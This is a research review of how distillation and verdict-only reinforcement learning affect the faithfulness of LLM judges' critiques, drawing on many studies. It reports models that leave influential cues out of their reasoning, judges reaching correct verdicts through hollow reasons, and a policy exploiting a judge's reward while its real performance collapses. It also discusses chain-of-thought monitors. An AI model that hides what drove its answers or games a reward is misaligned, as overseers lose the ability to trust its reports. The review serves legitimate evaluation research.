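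The judges did even worse on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the answer that follows the instruction less well looks more polished. Across four test sets, Prometheus was right 17 to 33 percent of the time and Auto-J 21 to 47 percent, both below the 50 percent expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 64 to 77 percent. Both judges had copied GPT-4's critiques without acquiring its ability to look past polish. These tests measure only verdicts, so they show that the students lack some of the teacher's abilities, but they don't show whether the students still allege flaws as often as the teacher does.

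Prometheus's harshness is a hint that copied critiques might be disconnected from the student's verdict. Four fifths of its training critiques were about answers that GPT-4 had written to deserve less than the top score. If Prometheus found fault as often in better answers, it would seem too critical, which was the annotators' main complaint. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may be "biased towards not being optimistic generally", but they didn't test the cause.

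### When better verdicts don't bring better critiques

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) provide some of the closest evidence on judges in *RefCritic*. Their critics read a solution to a mathematics problem, say whether it is correct and suggest improvements. They trained two 14-billion-parameter critics on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. They then gave each new critique to the model that had written the solution and measured how often it solved the problem on a second attempt, using problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school competition.

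| Solver and base model of the critic | Critic | Verdicts correct | Problems solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | – | 14.4% |
| | Before training | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| | After copying critiques | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | None | – | 49.2% |
| | Before training | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| | After copying critiques | 78.9% | 51.4% |

The verdicts improved a lot, but the critiques became barely more useful. Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached the correct verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning. The critics' suggestions were vague or just restated the problem.

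The jump from 51.8 to 80.6 percent may simply reflect the trained critic learning to say "wrong" more often. Qwen2.5-14B solved only 14.4 percent of the problems, so a critic that called every solution wrong would be right 85.6 percent of the time if the test used an unfiltered set of solutions. Filtering solutions by the trained critic's verdicts before a majority vote raised accuracy only from 19.2 to 19.3 percent with eight solutions per problem, which supports this suspicion.

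The R1-Qwen results are better evidence because about half of R1-Qwen's solutions were correct, so a critic that always gave the same verdict could not score 78.9 percent. Copying critiques also improved the verdicts here without clearly improving revision. The apparent drop in the revision score from 52.1 to 51.4 percent is unreliable, because another comparison in the paper shows a rise from 50.0 to 51.3 percent after the critic was trained.

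The solvers could use advice when it was good enough. After further reinforcement learning on the verdict alone, the Qwen2.5 critic's advice raised the solver's success rate to 18.5 percent, and the R1-Qwen critic's raised it to 55.1 percent. Copying 10,000 critiques therefore hadn't been enough to make the critics' advice as useful as it could be. But a critique such as "Step 4 is wrong" may determine the critic's verdict without showing a solver how to fix the step.

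*Critique-RL* (2025) reports a related failure in SuperCorrect, a comparison method that trains a model to prefer DeepSeek-R1's critiques over its own. In tests on school mathematics, the resulting critic was poor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The paper suggests this happened because the training simply treated the teacher's text as good and the student's as bad. A student could satisfy that objective by recognizing the teacher's style, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

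### Copying the style of reasoning

*SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, April 2025) argues more broadly that imitation transfers style more readily than ability. It studies models that answer questions about images. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, can't see images, so it received written captions and, for some datasets, extra information such as the instructions used to draw the picture. The students had to learn to write the same reasoning from the image itself. A judge is in a similar position when its teacher knows facts that it doesn't.

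The students produced what Chen and colleagues call "pseudo reasoning paths", which contained hesitation and apparent insight but also many uninformative or incorrect steps. Their average accuracy on six visual reasoning benchmarks fell sharply. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 31.8 before training, 21.6 after copying 25,000 examples and 12.7 after copying 126,000.

Copying 55,000 examples that included moments of insight gave a result of 21.3. The researchers blame imitating these moments, but the other two training sets excluded them and did as badly or worse, so something else about the training must have caused much of the damage. The mismatch between what the teacher and the student could see is an obvious candidate.

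The study measured accuracy and illustrated the change in style with examples. It didn't alter the students' reasoning to see whether their answers depended on it. Depending heavily on bad reasoning would also lower a model's accuracy.

### Critiques written to justify a known verdict

Prometheus was trained on label-conditioned critiques, which the teacher wrote after being given the verdict, and RM-R1 was partly trained on critiques of this kind. The student has to write its own critiques without being given the verdict, so it may learn to state a conclusion confidently before it has any grounds for one.

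Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a known answer shapes the reasoning written to reach it. Their data were ordinary chat requests with reference responses, not judgments. Write $Q$ for the request, $A$ for the known response and $R$ for the reasoning. They used three measures:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the response's distinctive words that already appear in the reasoning, apart from words in the request.
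- Trajectory anchoring is how much knowing the response reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token of the reasoning.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the reasoning makes it to predict the response.

Trajectory anchoring uses entropy, $H$, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

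Suppose a teacher is judging an email and its next word will be either "concise" or "incomplete". If both words are equally likely without the verdict, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Given the verdict that this email won, "concise" might have a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits. The verdict has removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty at that word, and trajectory anchoring averages such reductions over the whole text.

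One remedy is to tell the teacher to reason without revealing the answer. The table compares this with plain prompting and with a method that first outlines abstract steps, such as "plan" and "evaluate", then fills them in. All scores use the same scale, from little influence of the known response to a great deal.

| Instructions to the teacher | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
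| Explain the known response | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal it until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the teacher to hide the response slightly reduced the visible overlap, but it increased the response's influence on each next word. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and end up thinking of it. Their explanation is an analogy, but the result is a good reason not to judge such critiques by whether they give the verdict away early.

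The effect on students is less clear. Training on reasoning written with the response visible lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME from 70.0 to 33.3 percent. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their training data lacked comparable mathematics, so much of the loss may be unrelated to rationalization.

A smaller experiment compared answer-visible reasoning with reasoning the teacher wrote without seeing the response. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, students trained on answer-visible reasoning scored 44.0, and students trained on the other kind scored 45.2. With another teacher, the scores were 35.4 and 37.8. Showing the teacher the response therefore lowered scores only slightly. Students trained on outline-first reasoning did better than both groups, even though their teacher had also seen the response.

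*SCOTT*'s first remedy makes the teacher's words depend more on the known answer, while Peng and colleagues try to make them depend less. Both can be right, because they address different problems. Reasoning that clearly singles out one answer gives the student something to base its answer on, but the student also has to be able to find that reasoning without being given the answer. "A has 74 words, under the limit of 80" meets both requirements. "A is clearly the stronger email" singles out A, but it doesn't show the student when to write the same about another email.

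A critique that supports its verdict should make the verdict easy to predict, so high probabilistic anchoring is not always a fault.

### Legal judgments: the order of the argument

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, tested how a teacher argues for a known outcome. Their models predict the articles of law, the charge and the sentence from the facts of a Chinese criminal case. Like AI judges, these models give reasons and then a verdict, though they don't evaluate other models' answers.

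A teacher model received each case with the court's judgment and wrote reasoning to explain it. Without constraints, it tended to state the outcome and then justify it. The researchers' standard prompt instead required it to extract the facts, find the relevant law, determine the charge and only then predict the sentence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on each kind of reasoning, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both resulting models.

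To test the finished models, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. A model passed if its cited law, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction. The model trained on step-by-step arguments passed in 83 percent of cases, and the one trained on arguments that started from the outcome passed in 60 percent. Both teachers had been given the outcome, so the form of their arguments must have made the difference. A label-conditioned critique can apparently still be a good training example if it starts from the facts.

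This is the most direct evidence that rationalized training text harms a student, but Kang and colleagues compared the two prompts on this test only after reinforcement learning that also rewarded consistency between the steps. Before that stage, they compared only the accuracy of the predicted sentences, and the step-by-step student scored slightly higher (0.422 against 0.404).

The test also measures whether the prediction responds to the facts, not whether it depends on the reasoning. Kang and colleagues take the results as evidence that the reasoning drives the prediction, but a model that ignored its reasoning and predicted the sentence directly from the facts would also change its prediction when the facts changed.

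Their other results are evidence against the general claim that copying disconnects reasoning from facts. The untrained model passed in 43 percent of cases. After copying the step-by-step reasoning, but before any reinforcement learning, it passed in 61 percent.

### Distilled models that depend on their reasoning

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It compared three kinds of models on multiple-choice questions covering common sense, short mysteries, the American law school admission test (LSAT) and graduate-level science. The distilled models were three students of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The reinforcement-learned models were Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The instruction-tuned models were two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama, which had learned from examples and human feedback but had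 no special training in long reasoning.

The researchers had each model answer immediately, then again after reasoning. The distilled models changed their answers 65 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for the instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for the models trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled models often changed a wrong answer to a correct one. If copying had taught them to write reasoning that had no effect on their answers, they should have changed their answers least.

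Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. It stayed mostly flat for the instruction-tuned models, except on hard questions. It rose for the distilled models, often sharply at the last step. The researchers take this rise as a sign that the whole chain of reasoning was necessary, but it could also mean that the last step stated the answer and the model copied it.

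The 65 percent figure needs careful interpretation because many of the distilled models' first answers were close to random. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 19 percent before reasoning and 86 percent after. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 of the same size scored 87 percent before and 86 percent after. A model that first picks one of the five options at random will change its answer about 80 percent of the time if its final answer doesn't depend on the first. The distilled models may have lost the ability to answer immediately, perhaps because they had learned always to reason first.

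The pattern also varies by task. On LSAT reading comprehension, the same distilled model scored 86 percent both before and after reasoning. On the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions, which are logic puzzles, reasoning raised the score of Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, from 32 to 89 percent. That was a larger gain than the distilled model's, which went from 37 to 80 percent. Any of these models can depend on its reasoning when the question is hard to answer without it.

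The study shows that distillation can produce strong dependence, but not that copying critiques always does. DeepSeek-R1 worked out its answers in long traces, whereas Prometheus learned from short, label-conditioned critiques. Common-sense questions also differ from a comparison of two emails, where a judge may identify a likely winner immediately.

### Why dependence is not disclosure

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether the models' reasoning cited what had influenced their answers. They added a misleading cue to the question, either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer or metadata that looked hidden and contained an answer key. When a model switched to the suggested answer, GPT-4.1 checked whether the model's reasoning cited the cue as a reason. The scores below are roughly the share of these switches where it did, adjusted for switches that would have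 happened by chance. Each range covers all models of that kind on two sets of questions.

| Kind of model | Answers changed by reasoning | Professor's opinion acknowledged | Metadata acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | 0.01–0.11 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 24% | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.72 |
| Distilled | 65% | 0.33–0.51 | 0.00–0.41 |

The distilled models changed their answers the most but weren't the most likely to acknowledge the cues. The two smaller ones acknowledged the metadata in at most 7 percent of cases. Even when they didn't mention a cue, their reasoning often raised the probability of the suggested answer step by step. The reinforcement-learned models, by contrast, sometimes acknowledged a cue even though their reasoning had hardly affected the answer, because they had favoured the suggested answer from the start.

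A judge can fail in the same way. Suppose it sees email A first, and this makes it more likely to write "A is clearer and better organized". It then reads its own sentence and chooses A. If the sentence had praised B, the judge would have chosen B, so the critique did cause the verdict. But the critique favoured A because A was first, and it doesn't mention this. Tests that change the critique can detect its effect on the verdict, but not what affected the critique.

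Judges that were not distilled can also leave influences on their verdicts out of their critiques. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges with only a prompt and no special training favoured answers labelled as new or as human-written, but didn't acknowledge the labels in their critiques. A distilled judge that leaves out such an influence may have done so before training, or may have copied the habit from its teacher.

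### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have swapped, corrupted or deleted the critiques of Prometheus, Auto-J or a similar distilled judge to see whether the verdict changes. Vasava and Jiang worked with Prometheus 2, but they made it give the rating first, so there was no critique to alter.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) changed the internal activations of 41 judges but not their critiques. They distinguish three claims: that a judge's activations contain information about the better answer, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used that information. Their experiments support the first two. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, verdicts from 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6 percent of the time, while small classifiers that read the judges' activations reached 84.6 percent. The classifiers still reached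 68.6 percent after the researchers removed the influence of surface features such as length. A judge's activations can therefore contain useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect, and the same could be true of its critique.

The missing experiment would train three copies of one base model on the same answers and verdicts. One copy would learn from critiques by a teacher that reached its own verdicts, another from label-conditioned critiques, and the third from verdicts alone. An untrained copy with a suitable prompt would show which habits the base model already had.

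Swapping in a different critique is a better test than deleting the critique, though deletion would be simpler. A judge that has always written a critique may do badly without one simply because the situation is unfamiliar. The distilled models' near-random first answers show this problem. The substitute should also be true, because a careful judge would be right to reject a false one. Suppose email A keeps to the 80-word limit but omits the booking number, while email B includes the number but has 95 words. One substitute critique could focus on the word limit and the other on the booking number, without either naming a winner.

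If the probability of choosing A falls from 0.85 after the first critique to 0.30 after the second, the judge's verdict depends on the content of the critique. If the probability stays near 0.85 after both, and also after a critique of two unrelated emails, the critique doesn't affect the verdict. If the probability moves only when the researcher adds "so B is better", the verdict follows the critique's conclusion and depends little on its reasons.

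Testing for copied allegations requires changing the answers instead. Researchers would plant a factual error in some long answers, leave matching answers correct, and let each judge write its own critique. A judge that detects errors will allege them mainly in the flawed versions, while one that has only learned its teacher's habits will allege them about equally often in both. Training the second kind of judge on data where the teacher criticized 30 percent of long answers instead of 70 percent should also lower its rate of allegations on the same test answers.

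## Does rewarding only the verdict degrade the critique?

Two groups measured a judge's critiques before training, after reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, and after training that also rewarded good reasons. This is close to the experiment that is missing for distillation. Both groups measured reason agreement, but neither altered a critique to see whether the verdict would change. Their results therefore show what happened to the content of the critiques, but give only indirect evidence of what happened to the critiques' influence on the verdicts.

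### The same judge with two rewards

Wang and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained two Alibaba models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, as judges. The training data was HelpSteer3, in which human experts chose the better of two answers and explained why. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. Both versions of the training used GRPO with eight attempts per pair and two passes through the data, and they differed only in the reward.

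The verdict-only judge earned 1 for agreeing with the human label and 0 otherwise. The other judge earned

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}},$$

so a wrong verdict earned nothing and a correct one earned only as much as its reasons deserved. Write $|H|$ for the number of reasons the expert gave, $P_k$ for the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match one of them, and $m_k$ for whether reason $k$ itself matches (1 or 0). Then

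$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_k P_k\, m_k.$$

Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match. The score is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If the matches came fourth and fifth instead, it would be $(1/4 + 2/5)/4$, or about 0.16. The judge therefore scores higher by putting the expert's reasons first.

After the judges were trained, DeepSeek-R1 compared their reasons with the experts' on two test sets. A different group of annotators wrote the reasons for the creative-writing set.

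| Rationale consistency | General (1,000 pairs) | Creative writing (207 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Verdict reward only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Verdict and reasons rewarded | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Rewarding only the verdict lowered the judge's original score by about 16 percent on the general set and 30 percent on creative writing. Rewarding reasons raised the score a lot on the general set, which comes from the same source as the training data, but by only 0.0141 on creative writing. Some of the gain on the general set may come from the judge learning what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

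During training, the two judges' agreement with the human verdicts rose almost identically, while the scores for their reasons diverged. The formula for the verdict reward predicts this pattern.

### What the verdict-only judge wrote instead

Wang and colleagues also sorted the individual reasons by type. Before training, 93.6 percent cited specific evidence from the answers. After training on verdicts alone, only 45.4 percent did, while 32.7 percent named a criterion without locating the problem, as in "the code has a logical error", and 21.8 percent were generic or about style, as in "Response B is more detailed". When training rewarded the reasons, 98.7 percent cited evidence.

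DeepSeek-R1 then labelled each reason for seven flaws. A single reason can have several.

| Flaw | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict and reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided praise, with no comparison | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |
| Style only (format, length or tone) | 3.81% | 26.24% | 2.99% |
| Impossible to check against the answers | 2.31% | 21.17% | At most 0.21% |
| Vague claim of correctness | 1.1% | 12.1% | At most 0.21% |
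| Vague claim of relevance | 1.1% | 10.2% | At most 0.21% |
| Conclusion that doesn't follow | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Contradiction of another reason | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

When only its verdicts were rewarded, the judge's critiques became vague and one-sided, but rarely incoherent. Wang and colleagues take the one-sided praise as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That is plausible, but they didn't test when the judge made its choice.

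One published example suggests that the fall in rationale consistency overstates the damage. In it, a user asked for a list of a video-game character's moves. The human experts faulted answer B for getting the name of the setting wrong, formatting inconsistently, and leaving out a section on unique abilities. The judge identified one of these problems before training, none after training on verdicts alone, and all three after training on verdicts and reasons. But the judge trained on verdicts alone wrote that answer A includes all the required sections, including the one on unique abilities. Its critique apparently contained the same difference, expressed as praise for A.

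Praise got no credit because the reference lists contain only problems. Wang and colleagues used a model to condense the experts' comments and told it to drop anything that didn't point out an error or a possible improvement. A judge that switches from criticizing the loser to praising the winner will therefore lose points even if it detects the same things. The lack of credit for praise can't explain why so many more reasons became impossible to check.

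Another example shows an error that training didn't cause. Two answers give different options for a programming tool, and the experts say that the option in answer A doesn't exist. The verdict-only judge labels it the tool's actual option. The judge had already labeled A's option correct before training, although Wang and colleagues present the error as degraded reasoning.

They call the general pattern "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model behaves well during training because it is pursuing some other goal. Here it means only that the judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the judge was pursuing another goal.

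### Better reasons, better verdicts

The judges trained on both verdicts and reasons were also more accurate. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors and ignore misleading style, and JudgeBench contains the difficult pairs on which the early distilled judges did badly.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
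| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The combined reward gives the judge more information than the verdict reward, which could explain the better verdicts even if better critiques didn't cause them. Part of that information comes from an expert's reasons, which identify the errors that mattered, while a label gives only the verdict. The judge can also keep learning when all eight attempts reach the correct verdict, because the combined reward can still be higher for attempts with better reasons. It learns nothing from the verdict reward in that case.

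Wang and colleagues then used each of the two larger judges to train a policy and tested it on the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2. On the general prompts, the policy scored 12.61 percent before this training, 19.10 with the verdict-only judge and 21.22 with the other judge. On creative writing, the scores were 41.12, 62.00 and 69.08. The uncertainty ranges for the two judges overlap on the general prompts but not on creative writing. So the judge with hollower critiques still improved the policy a great deal, though less than the other judge did.

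### Rewarding only the reasons

If verdict rewards neglect the reasons, an alternative is to reward only the reasons. When Wang and colleagues tried this, 7.8 percent of the resulting critiques contradicted the verdict. The judge no longer had any incentive to get the verdict right or to make it follow from the critique.

Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them was worse in this respect. With

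$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{reasons}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{verdict}},$$

When the rewards for the critique and the verdict were added, 16.5 percent of critiques contradicted the verdict, compared with 0.9 percent when they were multiplied. A sum rewards each part separately. If the judge lists reasons that favour B but predicts that the label is A, it can earn both rewards by giving those reasons and answering A. A product also rewards this combination, but it gives no reward for good reasons with a wrong verdict, so the judge has less to gain by treating the two as separate tasks.

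The sum still gave slightly higher accuracy than the product, at 87.8 versus 87.1 percent on RM-Bench and 83.1 versus 82.0 percent on JudgeBench. A developer who compared only accuracy would therefore have chosen the sum, even though that judge's critiques contradict its verdicts about one time in six.

Wang and colleagues give no contradiction rate for the verdict-only judge, so it is unclear whether its vaguer critiques still supported its verdicts.

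### R-Align: a decline in one judge out of two

Lai and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *R-Align*, starting from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Their training data combined HelpSteer3 with other preference pairs, including 8,000 on code and about 10,000 on mathematics. They trained two versions of each judge with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. One version received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. The other received it only if the verdict was correct and a grading model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked the critique as giving the main reasons in a reference critique.

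The table shows verdict accuracy, followed by spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose critiques miss the reference reasons.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 72.9 / 45.8 | 82.7 / 24.6 | 62.2 / 45.2 |
| 8B, verdict reward only | 72.9 / 44.6 | 89.2 / 25.9 | 63.7 / 47.4 |
| 8B, verdict and reasons | 73.1 / 34.6 | 89.8 / 21.7 | 63.6 / 34.9 |
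| 14B, before training | 74.1 / 40.0 | 87.9 / 20.1 | 65.2 / 36.9 |
| 14B, verdict reward only | 75.5 / 46.9 | 88.1 / 29.0 | 65.7 / 45.7 |
| 14B, verdict and reasons | 76.3 / 29.2 | 92.0 / 14.6 | 65.7 / 26.9 |

The verdict reward worsened the 14B judge's reasons on all three test sets, by 6.9 to 8.9 points, while that judge's accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. The 8B judge's spurious correctness fell slightly on one test set and rose slightly on the other two. On RewardBench 2, the share of all pairs on which the 8B judge gave a correct verdict with accepted reasons rose from 62.4 to 66.1 percent, because it got many more verdicts right. Lai and colleagues' conclusion that rewarding only outcomes encourages superficial reasoning fits the 14B judge much better than the 8B judge.

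The larger judge gave better reasons at first, but it lost most of that advantage after training on verdicts alone. The two judges then scored within about 3 points of each other on every test set. The smaller judge's critiques may have stayed about as good as before because their reasons were weaker to begin with.

Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict lowered spurious correctness in every case and barely reduced accuracy. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy, with a reward of +1 when the judge preferred the policy's answer to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks.

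| Judge supplying the reward | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdict reward only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Verdict and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the judge on verdicts alone barely changed the policy's scores, while training it on reasons as well added about 2 points. With the 8B judges, rewarding reasons raised the policy's score on the chat benchmark WildBench from 84.3 to 89.2 but lowered its score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 30.3 to 26.9.

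Lai and colleagues also report that accuracy hardly predicts how useful a judge will be for training. Across the judges they used, the average score of the policy trained with each judge had a correlation of only 0.366 with the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3, but 0.947 with the share of pairs where both verdict and reasons were right. Much of this contrast comes from one judge, the larger of those from *Reward Reasoning Model*. The policy trained with it earned steadily higher rewards while its actual performance collapsed. Without that judge, the published figures for the other six give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for verdict and reasons together. The collapse is still a warning, because the judge's accuracy did not predict it.

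### How much depends on the graders

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test's reference critiques and graded the judges against them. It also wrote the references for R-Align's training data, often with access to the correct verdict. This favours the judges trained on reasons, because Gemini graded them after they had learned to give its reasons.

The 14B judge's decline is much harder to explain this way. The verdict-only judge never trained on Gemini's references, and the same model graded it before and after training. The decline also appears on HelpSteer3, where Gemini merged reviews that people had written. Wang and colleagues also found a decline with human reasons and a different grader.

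Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's grading against human annotators on 53 critiques, and the two agreed well, with an F1 of 0.904. But the annotators also compared each critique with Gemini's version of the right reasons, so the check supports Gemini's matching without showing that its reference reasons include every good one. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid arguments can lead to the same verdict, but reply that strong models rarely miss the reference reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning missed them for only 11.7 percent of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, so the references are evidently not specific to Gemini. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by asking whether a critique gives valid, well-supported reasons for its verdict, whether or not they match a reference.

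### Worse reasons could be more honest ones

Low reason agreement doesn't make a critique unfaithful, so the verdict-only judges may simply have learned to choose well-formatted answers and reported this accurately.

Some indirect evidence counts against this charitable reading. About a quarter of the verdict-only judge's reasons in Wang and colleagues' experiment concerned only style. If style decided its verdicts that often, it should do badly on RM-Bench, yet the larger verdict-only judge got 84.9 percent right. It probably used information about content that it left out of its reasons. This isn't conclusive, because the judge may have given fewer stylistic reasons on RM-Bench than on the pairs where Wang and colleagues counted them.

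The judge may also check the answers before it writes its list of reasons. Wang and colleagues allowed it up to 12,000 tokens and describe its output as a thinking process, but they measured only the reasons it listed at the end. If the checking happens in the longer reasoning, the final list could become vague without affecting the verdict. That would leave people who read only the list worse off, but might not affect those who read the whole text.

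### Replacing the reasoning in trained image judges

The most direct evidence on causal dependence comes from models that judge images. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL to write about an image's technical quality and then score it. They rewarded the models only when their scores were close to human ratings or ranked the images in the same order.

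The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning about one image with its reasoning about another, but kept the original image. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings.

| Model | Own reasoning | Swapped reasoning, ratings of the image shown | Swapped reasoning, ratings of the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| 7B, rewarded for close scores | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
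| 7B, rewarded for correct order | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| 32B, before training | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| 32B, rewarded for close scores | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

Before training, both models based their scores on the text and ignored the image. After training, the 7B models based their scores mostly on the image, especially when rewarded for correct order. The 32B model still relied more on the text than on the image. Verdict rewards therefore reduced the models' dependence on their written reasoning, almost completely in one case and only partly in another.

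This made the models harder to audit, because the text explains less of the score, but also harder to mislead. A model that scores a sharp photograph as blurry because the text calls it blurry is judging badly. The untrained models followed their reasoning text even though they didn't need it. When the researchers replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, the scores were about as accurate as before.

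The reasoning became more useful. When the untrained 7B model scored images using text from the trained model rewarded for close scores, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.601 to 0.876. The opposite happened to the text judges' reasons. But "useful" here means only that the text helps a model predict the score, which it could do by calling the image "excellent" without explaining why. The trained model did almost as well with the untrained model's text (0.879), so it had also learned to score well without the better reasoning.

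### Reasoning models in general

Studies of models that solve problems instead of judging answers have found declines, improvements and no change.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure dependence, the researchers cut off the reasoning after each token $k$ and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model would give its final answer at that point. They then compared each $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after the full reasoning of $T$ tokens:

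$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it starts reasoning and this never changes, the score is 0. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last step and then jumps to 0.9, the score is about 0.53 bits.

Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles. On 17 of the 40, it became harder for another model to reach an unambiguous answer from the reasoning alone. Both counts are close to half, so the verdict reward didn't consistently raise or lower either measure. Both measures rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

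Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report more favourable results in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They inserted hints into questions and had another model read the reasoning to detect whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies this monitor's success rate on influenced answers by its success rate on the others. Averaged over two small reasoning models, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps of training, depending on the training data, and changed by between −0.04 and 0.09 in the next 500. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint in that period, so a temporary rise counts as a gain.

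The models with higher disclosure scores attended more to the question and often less to their own reasoning when they answered. Their improvements in disclosure therefore didn't seem to come from relying more on the reasoning. A model can disclose more of what influenced its answer even as that answer depends less on what it wrote.

Other results are less encouraging. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes 2025 work in which faithfulness rose early in training, then levelled off well short of complete faithfulness. When those models learned to exploit a flaw in the reward, they didn't become more likely to mention it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that training image-reading models for accuracy generally made their reasoning less faithful. *FaithRL* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO didn't meaningfully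 change the share of reasoning steps that agreed with a reference solution.

### What the decline depends on

Of the three judges with scores from before and after verdict-only training, two gave worse reasons on every test set afterward, and the third's reasons hardly changed. A speech judge in *SpeechCritic* (2026), however, cited its evidence more accurately after training on verdicts. A decline is therefore common in judges that can already reason well, but it isn't inevitable.

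Chance may explain some of the variation. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated the same accuracy-only training with three random seeds and found larger differences between those runs than between different rewards. The 8B judge's changes of 1 or 2 points in *R-Align* could easily be noise. The 14B judge's decline is larger, but the results on its three test sets all come from the same trained model, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

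Whether critiques degrade seems to depend mostly on whether the task requires written reasoning. In the puzzle study, researchers also trained models to answer immediately. On puzzles where the written reasoning had become both unimportant and unclear, these models did about as well as the ones that wrote reasoning, and on average slightly better. On the remaining puzzles, the models that wrote reasoning did 18 percentage points better. This fits the earlier finding that judges trained without critiques did almost as well on chat but much worse on mathematics and code. It also suggests that critiques of ordinary emails and essays are the most likely to degrade, even though people have no answer key for these and would most like an explanation.

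The training problems also can't be too hard for the model. When Xiong and colleagues trained their smaller model on mathematics problems that it usually got wrong, its average score for disclosure was 0.21, compared with 0.39 on easy problems. They suspect that correct answers were too rare to reinforce any consistent way of reasoning.

The labels matter as well, because a verdict reward strengthens any habit that predicts them. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a note to each request that described the image's source as good or bad. They trained one model with notes that matched the human ratings about 90 percent of the time and another with random notes, then gave both models misleading notes. The model trained with informative notes did no better than chance, with a correlation of −0.027, while the one trained with random notes still reached 0.819. The notes had moderately swayed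 the model before training, so the same reward made this bias severe when the notes were informative and removed it when they were random.

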